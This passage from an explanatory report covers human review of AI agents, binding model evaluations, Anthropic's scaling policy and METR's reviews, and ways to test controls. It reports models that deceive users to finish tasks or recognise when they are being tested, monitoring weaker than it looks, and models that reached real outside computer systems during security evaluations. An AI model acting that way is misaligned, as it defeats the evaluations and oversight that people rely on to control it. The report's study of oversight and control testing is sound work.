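| 100 refunds chosen by a good rule | 4.8 minutes | 30 | 27 |
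| 100 refunds chosen at random | 4.8 minutes | about 5 | 4 or 5 |

Concentrating on 100 refunds is better than glancing at all of them only if those 100 include at least 12 of the 50 frauds. The value of selective review therefore depends heavily on the rule that selects the cases.

Developers can make interruptions rare. Cursor, which makes a programming agent, says that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats in its automatic mode lead to an interruption. Those figures don't measure whether the system interrupts the right actions.

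### Saving live review for irreversible actions

Several of these sources broadly agree that live review should be kept for the few actions that could do serious or irreversible harm. Anthropic still advises users to personally check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems a business runs on). Mitchell and colleagues would stop an agent before consequential steps, and Baum and colleagues include high stakes among their escalation triggers. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) says a step that only reads information may need no interruption, but that a person must review a consequential change before it happens and have an independent basis for judging it.

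The rule makes sense because people can often correct a reversible mistake later. But these sources recommend it without comparing it with other ways to use the same reviewing time, and the rule does not protect against several kinds of harm.

Irreversible actions can be common. The shop's agent may send hundreds of emails a day, and nobody can unsend them. If the clerk had to approve them all, the shop would be back to hurried review. It would instead have to rely on limits and filters for most emails, and accept that some bad ones will go out.

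The rule also doesn't protect people from wrong information. The browser agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied already asked for approval before irreversible actions. That could not help someone who was given the wrong price for an aquarium pass, because the agent didn't need approval to answer a question. The harm would come later, if the person relied on the answer.

An error may also occur long before the step that a person reviews. In the failed runs in Wang and colleagues' study, the typical error occurred about 18% of the way through and became visible much later. If the refund agent misreads a return record early on, the request that reaches the clerk may look correct. The clerk can catch the mistake only by checking the original record.

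Small, reversible actions can also add up to serious harm. The research-group leader could rebook any one of the meetings her agent declined, so the rule would never require her to review a refusal. She would have to find the pattern in the records, and by then a student might already have missed a deadline for lack of advice.

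## When evaluating a model limits its use

The broadest limit anyone can set on an AI agent in advance is to withhold its model or give only certain people access. Companies usually justify their decision to restrict or release a model with model evaluations.

### What an evaluation measures

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, such as break into a practice network or answer questions that come up in work with dangerous viruses. An *alignment evaluation* tests what it tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it deceives a user to finish a task. Developers also test their safeguards by having people try to get around them. Someone then has to infer the risk from the results. For example, a model that answers 80% of the virology questions correctly may or may not be able to guide a novice through months of laboratory work.

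An evaluation limits a model's use only if some possible result would change the decision to use it. Suppose the software company that supplies the shop's refund agent tests each new version on 500 fraudulent requests, and the latest version pays 15 of them, or 3%. The company can record and publish this number and still install the version in every shop the next day. If it would have done so whatever the result, the evaluation did not limit the model's use, however competent the testers were. The company is then like the clerk who approves every refund, except that its one approval covers everything the new version will do.

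### Four conditions for a binding evaluation

An evaluation reliably limits a model's use only if the threshold is fixed beforehand, the model could fail the test, someone who does not profit from the result verifies it, and failure has a consequence that the developer cannot waive alone. Suppose the supplier's contracts forbid it to install any version that pays more than 10 of the 500 fraudulent requests, and the shops hire a testing firm to run the test with realistic frauds. The new version fails, and the shops keep the old one. If any of the four conditions were missing, the same version could easily go into use.

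If nobody set a threshold beforehand, the supplier sees the 15 payments and decides that 3% is acceptable. The supplier may be right, since the old version might have made 20. But it could probably have justified 20 or 25 too, and then no result would count as a failure.

The test may also be too easy for any version to fail. If every fraudster in it claims a refund on an order that doesn't exist, the agent and every later version will score perfectly. Tests for dangerous abilities have a related problem. A low score on them is reassuring, but once a model scores near the maximum, the test is "saturated" and can no longer rule out the danger. This happened with Anthropic's tests of whether its models could automate research, according to *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's report,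 from February 2026, still concluded that the risk was very low, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

A supplier that runs the test itself can repeat it after a failure. A version that pays 3% of fraudulent requests in the long run has about an 11% chance of passing on one set of 500 fresh requests, but about a 46% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The supplier can then report the pass without falsifying anything, if it persuades itself that the failed runs were unrepresentative.

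Finally, if the supplier can grant itself an exception, the shops may get the new version on the same day as an accurate, independent report of the failure.

If all four conditions are met, the decision depends on the evaluation, but it can still be a bad decision. For example, a limit of 100 frauds in 500 would also bind the supplier, but it would protect almost nobody.

### What three companies have promised

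Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that connects evaluations to safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets thresholds for four dangers. A model crosses one threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The other three thresholds concern new kinds of these weapons, misaligned AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets, and the automation of research.

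For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and, separately, what it recommends for the whole industry. The plan for known chemical and biological weapons is fairly concrete. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, including classifiers that guard against dangerous requests. For misaligned systems and automated research, the plan consists mostly of research, monitoring and reporting. The recommendations for the industry go further, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

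Even a concrete promise depends on the safeguard working. In August, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month classifier gap, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. The gap made the company's assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons less favourable in retrospect.

Anthropic's own staff write the risk assessments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether an assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, after approving the report. The board and the Trust have to approve it only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create similar risks anyway.

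The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The Trust can also demand an external review and must agree to the choice of reviewer. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's securities filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

Anthropic's rule used to be stricter. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its influence and its ability to do safety research.

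Critics see the change as a retreat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays Nathan Calvin's complaints, including that the new version abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the new version as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's reasoning is fairly persuasive about long pauses in training, which could make a company lose its position without making anyone safer, but less persuasive about delaying a single product for a month. In either case, Anthropic is arguing that a company in a race should not bind itself, which supports the view that binding limits have to come from outside the company. Anthropic agrees to some extent, writing in the policy that outside bodies should ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

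The other two companies' 2025 frameworks also left the final decision to the developer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required sufficient safeguards before the company deployed a model with "high" capability in a dangerous field. For "critical" capability, it also required them during development. An internal advisory group made recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepted or rejected them, and a committee of the board oversaw the decisions. OpenAI could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it announced the change and judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

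Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, set "critical capability levels". Once a model reached one, the company was to review a safety case, a structured argument that the risk was acceptable, before releasing the model externally. Both frameworks were stricter as written than Anthropic's present one, because they made release conditional on safeguards or a review. But a company that judges its own safeguards can still release a model with inadequate ones by declaring them sufficient.

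An outside check on procedure would not fix this. About once a year, Anthropic has a third party review whether it followed its policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the company could pass every year while making poor decisions, as long as it followed those procedures.

### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses, among other things, whether the company's models might pursue harmful aims of their own in settings where that could lead to a catastrophe. Its argument combines the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. Anthropic rated the risk as low, up from "very low" in February. Its policy specifies no particular action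 for a change between these ratings.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk in July had indeed been low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

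One can agree with a conclusion but reject the argument for it, and here the difference matters in practice. A model that cannot carry out serious sabotage is safe in that respect, whatever its tendencies. Anthropic's policy allows this reasoning while the risk is only just becoming plausible. But the reasoning holds only until models become more capable, which Anthropic is working to achieve. By November, the company had released a newer model, Mythos 5.2, and a judgement about the limits of July's models is little evidence of what the newer one can do.

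The doubt about methods is whether they could have produced an unfavourable verdict. To use invented figures, suppose a reader is 70% confident beforehand that the risk is low. If the methods would give a "low" verdict 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is higher, that verdict should raise the reader's confidence only to about 73%. If they would give it only 20% of the time when the risk is higher, confidence should rise to about 92%. A favourable verdict is therefore weak evidence if an unfavourable one was never likely. Some models also show signs of recognising when someone is testing them, which weakens a good result, as METR (2026) warned about an earlier report.

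METR is more independent than Anthropic, with some qualifications. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but accepts access to models and free use of them from the companies it works with. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the text. Anthropic removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. But they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as fairly lightweight.

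Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The complaint about closeness looks weaker after METR's review found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The complaint about authority applies however candid METR is, because nothing in the policy would have obliged Anthropic to withdraw a model if METR had judged the risk to be high.

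The timing also kept the review from being a condition for using the models, so it was oversight in Manheim and Homewood's terms. It concerned models that Anthropic already had in July, and METR published it in October. Under the policy, risk reports appear every three to six months rather than with each new model, and Anthropic asks external reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving one.

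### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

In November, Anthropic announced that it had crossed its own threshold for automated research. Under its policy, either of two conditions is enough. The first is that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate that would occur without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. For the second condition, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

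"Twice the rate" means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If a normal year multiplies the effective resources behind a model by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies them by 9², or 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

The measurements are less exact than the threshold suggests. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document also included the words "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In the example above, that would mean growth of about 76 times a year instead of 81, a difference well within the uncertainty of such estimates. METR's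 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

Anthropic set this threshold in writing beforehand, but revised the definition in April and July 2026. Under the July revision, the threshold would not be met if AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. Anthropic explained its reasons and admitted that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". There is no sign that it changed the threshold to avoid meeting it, and four months later it declared the threshold met. Still, a developer that can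 revise a threshold twice in a year is not bound by it the way the supplier is bound by its contracts.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models. The day before, it had published a document on Mythos 5.2 in which it wrote that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. Using expectations is also sensible, because by the time an acceleration appears in test scores, the research behind it has already happened.

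What the declaration obliged Anthropic to do is set out in the policy.

| What the policy attaches to the threshold | Could it hold back a model? |
|---|---|
| Ambitious security research, logging of all critical AI development, regular alignment assessments and better internal testing of safeguards | No |
| Risk reports on this work, with external review | No, because reviewers can only comment |
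| A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, with delays until Anthropic has one | Only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model |
| Safeguards that match those of competitors, with delays until they do | Only if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk |

The commitments to delay apply in situations that seem unlikely. Several companies are developing models of similar strength, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that it is alone in doing so. Strong evidence about every competitor's safety is also hard to get. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies don't make standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

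Some of the milder duties may not have started either. The policy strictly requires a full external review when a report omits important information and covers a model that has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic counts only future models as crossing it, this requirement has not taken effect yet. Zinner reports that the company was still "evaluating the implications" of its finding.

So the declaration obliged Anthropic to do more security work, keep better records and publish more, but not to stop or slow anything. That makes Anthropic's honesty less surprising. On Mowshowitz's reading of the original filing, using AI to speed up AI research is the core of the company's business plan, so investors could take the crossed threshold as good news. A finding that forced Anthropic to withhold its next model would have tested its candour much more.

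Outsiders also cannot check the basis for the finding. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators far more access than before, but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable worry when the subject is AI R&D acceleration. But the redactions also leave the public with very little evidence for choosing between METR's conclusions and Anthropic's where they differ.

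### Models withdrawn at the government's demand

A government can impose a consequence that a developer cannot waive. But the executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 calls for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. Just Security notes that the order creates no mandatory licensing, and argues that the administration could not lawfully have required licensing without authority from Congress.

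Before that framework existed, the government had intervened twice. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. Export controls restrict which foreign people and countries may receive sensitive technology. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5.

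Later in June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of organisations that the government had approved. According to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, OpenAI had not planned this restriction and paused the release at the White House's request. RANE (2026) reports that the company said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", but called it the best way to work towards a wider release.

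Within weeks, the government had kept finished models from most of their users, which none of the companies' frameworks had required. It is much less clear whether evaluation results drove the decisions. The published accounts give security fears as the reason, as Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) does for Fable, and none mentions a score or a limit that either model exceeded. Officials may have had classified test results, but they cannot have been applying the new framework, because the government reportedly finalised it only in early August and then declined to publish it, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes.

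PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, as calling the arrangement "opaque" and "almost vibes-based." Axios' *AI+ Government* likewise describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules. If that is accurate, the government imposed a severe consequence without a published definition, the reverse of Anthropic's threshold, which had a published definition but few consequences. Developers can't test for a prohibited capability before release if they don't know what it is. They also have a reason to cultivate good relations with officials, which may protect their next model better than stronger safeguards would.

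Publishing a threshold would help, but someone would have to choose a good one. Tech Policy Press discusses basing it on the amount of computation used in training, which developers know in advance and regulators can measure. But developers can structure their work to stay below such a limit, and further training that uses little computation can change a model's capabilities without crossing the limit. The article therefore recommends computation only as an initial screen, alongside evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Those evaluations would need to meet the same conditions as any others.

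### Influence without compulsion

Defenders of voluntary evaluation can reply that it can be useful without binding anyone. A bad result may embarrass a company, drive away customers or persuade its engineers to object. Anthropic's policy partly relies on this. The company shares its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, lets staff report violations anonymously and promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. It also publishes safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and hopes that having to grade itself in public will make its teams meet them.

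An outside review led to at least one change before the reviewers had written anything. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' real computer systems during security evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. (These incidents are separate from the UK AI Security Institute's, in which testers had allowed internet access on purpose.) Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

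Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to examine, and the company found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. METR had no power to order any of this, but having to hand over the records exposed a gap that Anthropic had not found itself. The company could easily have kept quiet about it. The episode improved Anthropic's knowledge of its models but did not change who could use them.

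Other changes are closer to restraint. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their models' training to improve safety after a series of incidents. Public attention may well have contributed. But the companies were responding to things their models had already done, whereas evaluations are supposed to prompt such a response beforehand. The direct effects of METR's reviews have mostly been on documents. For example, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the February risk report after METR criticized it.

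The effect of publicity also depends on who would suffer the harm. If a shop learns that a refund agent pays 3% of fraudulent claims, it has a good reason to buy a different one, because the shop loses that money. But if an evaluation suggested that a model slightly raised the chance of a catastrophe, nearly all of the expected harm would fall on people who hadn't bought the model, so the shop might still choose it if it answered customers best.

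## How to test whether a control works

A shop's records can look the same whether or not its clerk's reviews stop fraud. A shop that wants to know whether the reviews work will probably still look at its records first, because they are easy to check.

### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose an AI agent proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and two people each review the whole list.

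| | Harmful actions rejected | Harmless actions rejected | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 9 of 10 | 291 of 9,990 | 97% | 90% |
| Reviewer B | 1 of 10 | 299 of 9,990 | 97% | 10% |

Both reviewers reject 300 actions, so a log of approvals and rejections shows the same totals for each. Only someone who knows which actions were harmful can tell that A stops nine times as many of them as B.

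An auditor could re-examine a sample of the approvals. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, gives 10% of decision logs as an example sampling rate. B approved nine harmful actions, and a random 10% sample of B's approvals would miss all nine about 39% of the time. The auditor would also have to recognise a harmful action, which B mostly failed to do.

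Totals can also hide differences in how carefully people review different cases. In one case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager prioritised candidates whom the recruitment tool had marked green, but only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a person made the final click. An auditor who sampled only successful candidates would find careful reviews, so the sample needs to include rejections too.

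### Planting known errors

A seeded fault is an error deliberately placed among real cases to see whether the reviewer catches it. The right answer is known in advance, so nobody has to search thousands of approvals for rare mistakes. Anthropic's trial used this method, with one seeded fault for each of its 1,053 testers.

The shop's owner can make seeded test cases by changing the names and dates in frauds that the shop discovered too late. The cases should vary in difficulty, and some should be frauds that fooled the agent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article on AI in software security, proposes a test set that combines the system's own faults, faults made independently of it and matched cases with no fault.

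This combination shows whether the reviewer and the system tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the agent recommends paying 10% of fraudulent requests, and the clerk misses 20% of the frauds that an investigator invented. If their mistakes were unrelated, 2% of frauds would get past both. But if the clerk misses 60% of the frauds that the agent recommended paying, 6% get past both. Ghanem calls the ratio of the actual figure to the expected one the coincident-failure ratio, which is 3 in this example. A ratio of 1 means the two fail independently. The higher the ratio, the more the clerk's catch rate on invented frauds overstates the protection the clerk adds.

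Seeded test cases should arrive in the normal queue at random times, including the end of a shift, and pass through the agent first so that the clerk sees the usual kind of confident summary. Each needs a mark that the clerk can't see but the payment program can detect, so that no money is paid if the clerk approves it. The EDPS checklist recommends regular "red team" anomalies, but only where the test doesn't harm reviewers' performance or affect the people whose cases they handle. A shop therefore shouldn't plant a fake fraud in a real customer's file. ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's guidance on auditing AI, similarly suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

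The score has to include how often the reviewer rejects the matched cases with no fault. A clerk who rejects 90% of the seeded frauds and 5% of the matching honest refund requests can tell them apart, but one who rejects 90% of the frauds and 85% of the honest requests is refusing most requests whether or not they are fraudulent.

### Fake threats in real luggage

Airports have long used seeded faults on a large scale. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the scans of about 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake image. The EU requires extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a set threshold.

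*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, reports the largest test of the method. They analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more fake threats also caught more real ones. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

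But the screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fake ones. The fake items were useful for comparing screeners, but they exaggerated how many real threats the screeners would catch. The study covers one airport, and its screeners were searching images rather than checking an AI system's recommendations. A shop can borrow the method, but may not get the same catch rate.

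Seeds may also improve the performance they measure. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments in which people missed more targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. Airports use fake threats partly to counter this effect. If a shop seeds its clerk's queue for a month and then stops, the clerk may become less watchful, and the measured catch rate may no longer apply.

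### How many seeds are enough

A clerk who catches 20 seeds out of 20 could still be missing one fraud in seven. Suppose a check misses a share *p* of all faults. If the seeds are independent, the probability that it catches all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05

If a test with *n* seeds produces no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate *p* is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*, when *p* is small. With no misses in 100 seeds, the miss rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 seeds without a miss. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, which increases the number of seeds needed to about 475 in total.

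This rule is most useful for filters and other software, because few human reviewers catch everything. If a clerk catches 80 of 100 seeded frauds, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. A test of that size can show that the clerk catches most frauds, but not that a new screen layout has raised the catch rate from 80% to 84%.

If the shop handles 1,000 refunds a week and adds 30 seeds, it needs ten weeks to reach 300 seeds. Combining several clerks' results is quicker but gives only their average.

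Judging one person takes more seeds than many organisations will have. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 fake threats per screener, depending on the half-year. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners had seen too few. A shop should therefore be slow to discipline a clerk over a few missed seeds, although pooling the same misses across clerks may reveal a problem with the process.

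The calculation is also valid only if the seeded faults represent the faults that matter. If all three hundred are copies of one edited receipt, the test only measures whether the clerk recognises that receipt.

### Seeds that are too easy or too familiar

A tester can plant only faults that somebody has thought of, and those may be easier to catch than real ones. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports an experiment that tested whether 83 professional screeners spotted fake threats because they looked artificial. In about one image in six, the fake item lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to find. The overall effect was small. Without such images, the airport's miss rate would have been about 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

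The choice of bags mattered much more. The detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers left out images of uncluttered bags. A terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag, just as a competent fraudster would avoid the clumsy receipts the shop has already caught.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeds. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average score on fake threats rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell from the data whether screeners had become better at finding threats or more familiar with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more of the easy ones when the average score approaches 90%. The shop could also compare its clerk's results on new and old seeds. If the clerk catches 95% of the old seeds and 60% of the new ones, the clerk has probably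 memorised the old ones.

Reviewers may also come to see the seeds as the only threat. A screener who learns that a bag contains no fake threat may assume that it contains no real one either. Covert tests reduce this risk, and they also test work that on-screen seeds can't, such as searching bags by hand. The shop could run a similar test by paying someone outside the company to attempt a fraud.

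### Other signs that a reviewer is working

Seeded faults show how often a reviewer fails, but not always why. Other measurements can help to find the cause.

The *override rate* is the share of a system's recommendations that the reviewer rejects or changes. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), regulators have advised that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. But reviewers should often agree with a good system, so the override rate means little unless compared with the system's error rate.

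Comparing the override rate with the system's error rate shows the largest share of errors the reviewer could be correcting. If the agent is wrong in 5% of cases and the clerk overrides 1%, the clerk corrects at most a fifth of its errors, even if every override is right. From 2014 to 2019, public employment offices in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into groups that got different levels of help. Staff could change the result, but early figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* suggest that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. If the software was wrong more often than that, most of its errors may well have gone uncorrected.

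A matching override rate is much weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have overridden the wrong cases. Reviewer B rejected 300 actions but caught only one of the 10 harmful ones. The ICO expects organisations to log the reasons for each override, which helps an auditor check whether the reviewer found real errors. Frequent, well-founded overrides may also mean the system is not ready. The EDPS checklist advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

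The shop needs a realistic standard for *review time*. It could ask experienced clerks to work through seeded cases without a deadline and measure how long they take. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that judgements about the same image can take different amounts of time. Confirming that it shows a person driving is quick, but deciding whether the driver is breaking the law takes longer. The shop should therefore set separate standards for routine and disputed returns. If the clerk usually takes much less time than the standard, careful review is unlikely.

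Recording a reviewer's judgement before they see the machine's answer helps show whether their mistakes come from a lack of skill or from deference. Suppose a clerk reviews 100 planted frauds that an AI agent recommends paying, and records a decision on each before and after seeing the recommendation. Approving a fraud before seeing the recommendation suggests a lack of skill, while rejecting it at first and then approving it suggests deference.

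- If the clerk rejects 80 beforehand and 78 afterwards, the recommendation has little effect.
- If the clerk rejects 80 beforehand and 45 afterwards, the clerk can recognise the frauds but gives way to the agent.
- If the clerk rejects 30 both times, hiding the recommendation won't help, and the clerk needs better records or more training.

Recording two decisions for every refund would be slow, but the shop could do it for a random sample. The EDPS checklist also suggests testing reviewers periodically without the system, which would show whether they have lost the skill to judge cases alone.

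Finally, the owner should find out *what happens to people who override the system*. According to the EDPS, some managers in the Polish employment offices discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The EDPS also describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records and sent people debt notices. Staff could in theory override it, but performance targets rewarded them for the number of notices they issued rather than for accuracy.

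Pressure on reviewers can be implicit. In experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, summarised by the EDPS, 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers like these might notice a biased refusal and still leave it in place, so training them to spot bias would not be enough.

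The shop's owner can check by following up the clerk's last twenty rejections and asking how many the manager reversed, whether the extra work counted against the clerk's targets, and whether the clerk is criticized more for a wrongful rejection than for a wrongful approval.

The clerk's power to stop the agent also needs a practical test, and Ghanem recommends timed drills. If the agent can issue ten refunds a minute of up to $100 each, and the clerk takes 12 minutes to find the right person and shut the agent down, the shop could lose $12,000.

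### Assuming that the model disobeys

Limits on an AI system need a different kind of test, because an agent that usually behaves well may never reach them. In the *substitution test*, the tester assumes that the model has been replaced by a hostile stranger who has the same tools and credentials but ignores every instruction. The tester lists what this stranger could still do, then tries those actions where they can't cause harm. The list will include any action that only the system prompt or the model's training was preventing.

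| What the shop's agent has | What a disobedient model could do | A safe trial |
|---|---|---|
| Refund tool with a $100 cap per order | Refund up to $100 on every order | Request 1,000 refunds on invented orders |
| Email tool | Send one customer's address to another, or promise free replacements | Send such messages between the owner's own accounts |
| Order search | Read every customer's purchases | Look up an invented customer who is not part of the conversation |
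| Access to files on its computer | Use any key it finds there | Search for keys and check what each one permits |

The last row is easy to forget. At PocketOS, a list of the agent's official tools would not have revealed the forgotten key.

A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same request, so repeating a $140 refund request three hundred times tells the tester almost nothing new. The tester learns more from varied requests, such as $100 exactly, $100.01, "140" sent as text, a refund in another currency, or two $70 refunds on one order at the same moment. A filter that uses a model may answer the same request inconsistently, so testing it requires both varied requests and enough trials to estimate its miss rate.

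These trials can cause harm, as the UK AI Security Institute found when it gave agents open internet access. Testing a separate copy of the shop's system, with invented customers and no real money, is much safer. But the copy may have a cap that someone forgot to install in the live system. The owner can check the live cap by requesting a $100.01 refund to their own card from the live payment program.

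The test is deliberately pessimistic. It shows what an agent could do, not how likely it is to do it. The shop may accept some of the risks and rely on instructions, training and filters. The test at least shows the owner which risks depend on those safeguards, and therefore where to measure how often they fail.

The owner also needs to know who can change a limit, because one that passes every trial can still be removed the next day. Attempts to raise the cap using a clerk's account or the agent's own credentials should fail. An authorised person should then make a small change on the test copy, and the owner should check that the log records the person, the time, and the old and new amounts. The log is much weaker evidence if whoever changes the cap can also edit the log. In Ghanem's framework, only people may change an agent's limits or disable a control, and the organisation records who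 widened the limits each time.

### Following a bad result to a decision

To test whether an evaluation can change what an organisation does, an investigator can trace the consequences of one unfavourable result. Suppose the supplier's new refund agent fails the fraud test in its contract. The investigator would ask who received the result, whether they had it before the release decision, and what they then did. Delaying the release or repairing the agent would be evidence of control, but merely acknowledging the result in a meeting would not.

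The investigator also has to consider what would have happened anyway. If the supplier delayed the release because its servers were down, the failed test made no difference. Emails and drafts from before the result can show what the supplier was planning to do.

One good example is not enough to show that a control works, especially if the supplier chose it. The investigator should ask for a list of every unfavourable result from the past year and trace what happened after each one, or after a random sample of them. If five of six failed versions went into use unchanged, the sixth shows only that a failed evaluation can affect what goes into use.

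If an evaluation produces no unfavourable results to trace, the agent may be good or the test may be too easy. To find out which, the supplier can check the evaluation itself with a seeded fault, by testing a version of the agent that it has deliberately made worse, for instance by removing its access to return records. If the weakened agent also passes, the test would probably miss a similar fault in a real release.

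Even a test that detects the fault may not meet the other conditions for a binding evaluation. For example, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research, but this did not create a duty to withhold a model.

### Checking Article 14 with a list or an experiment
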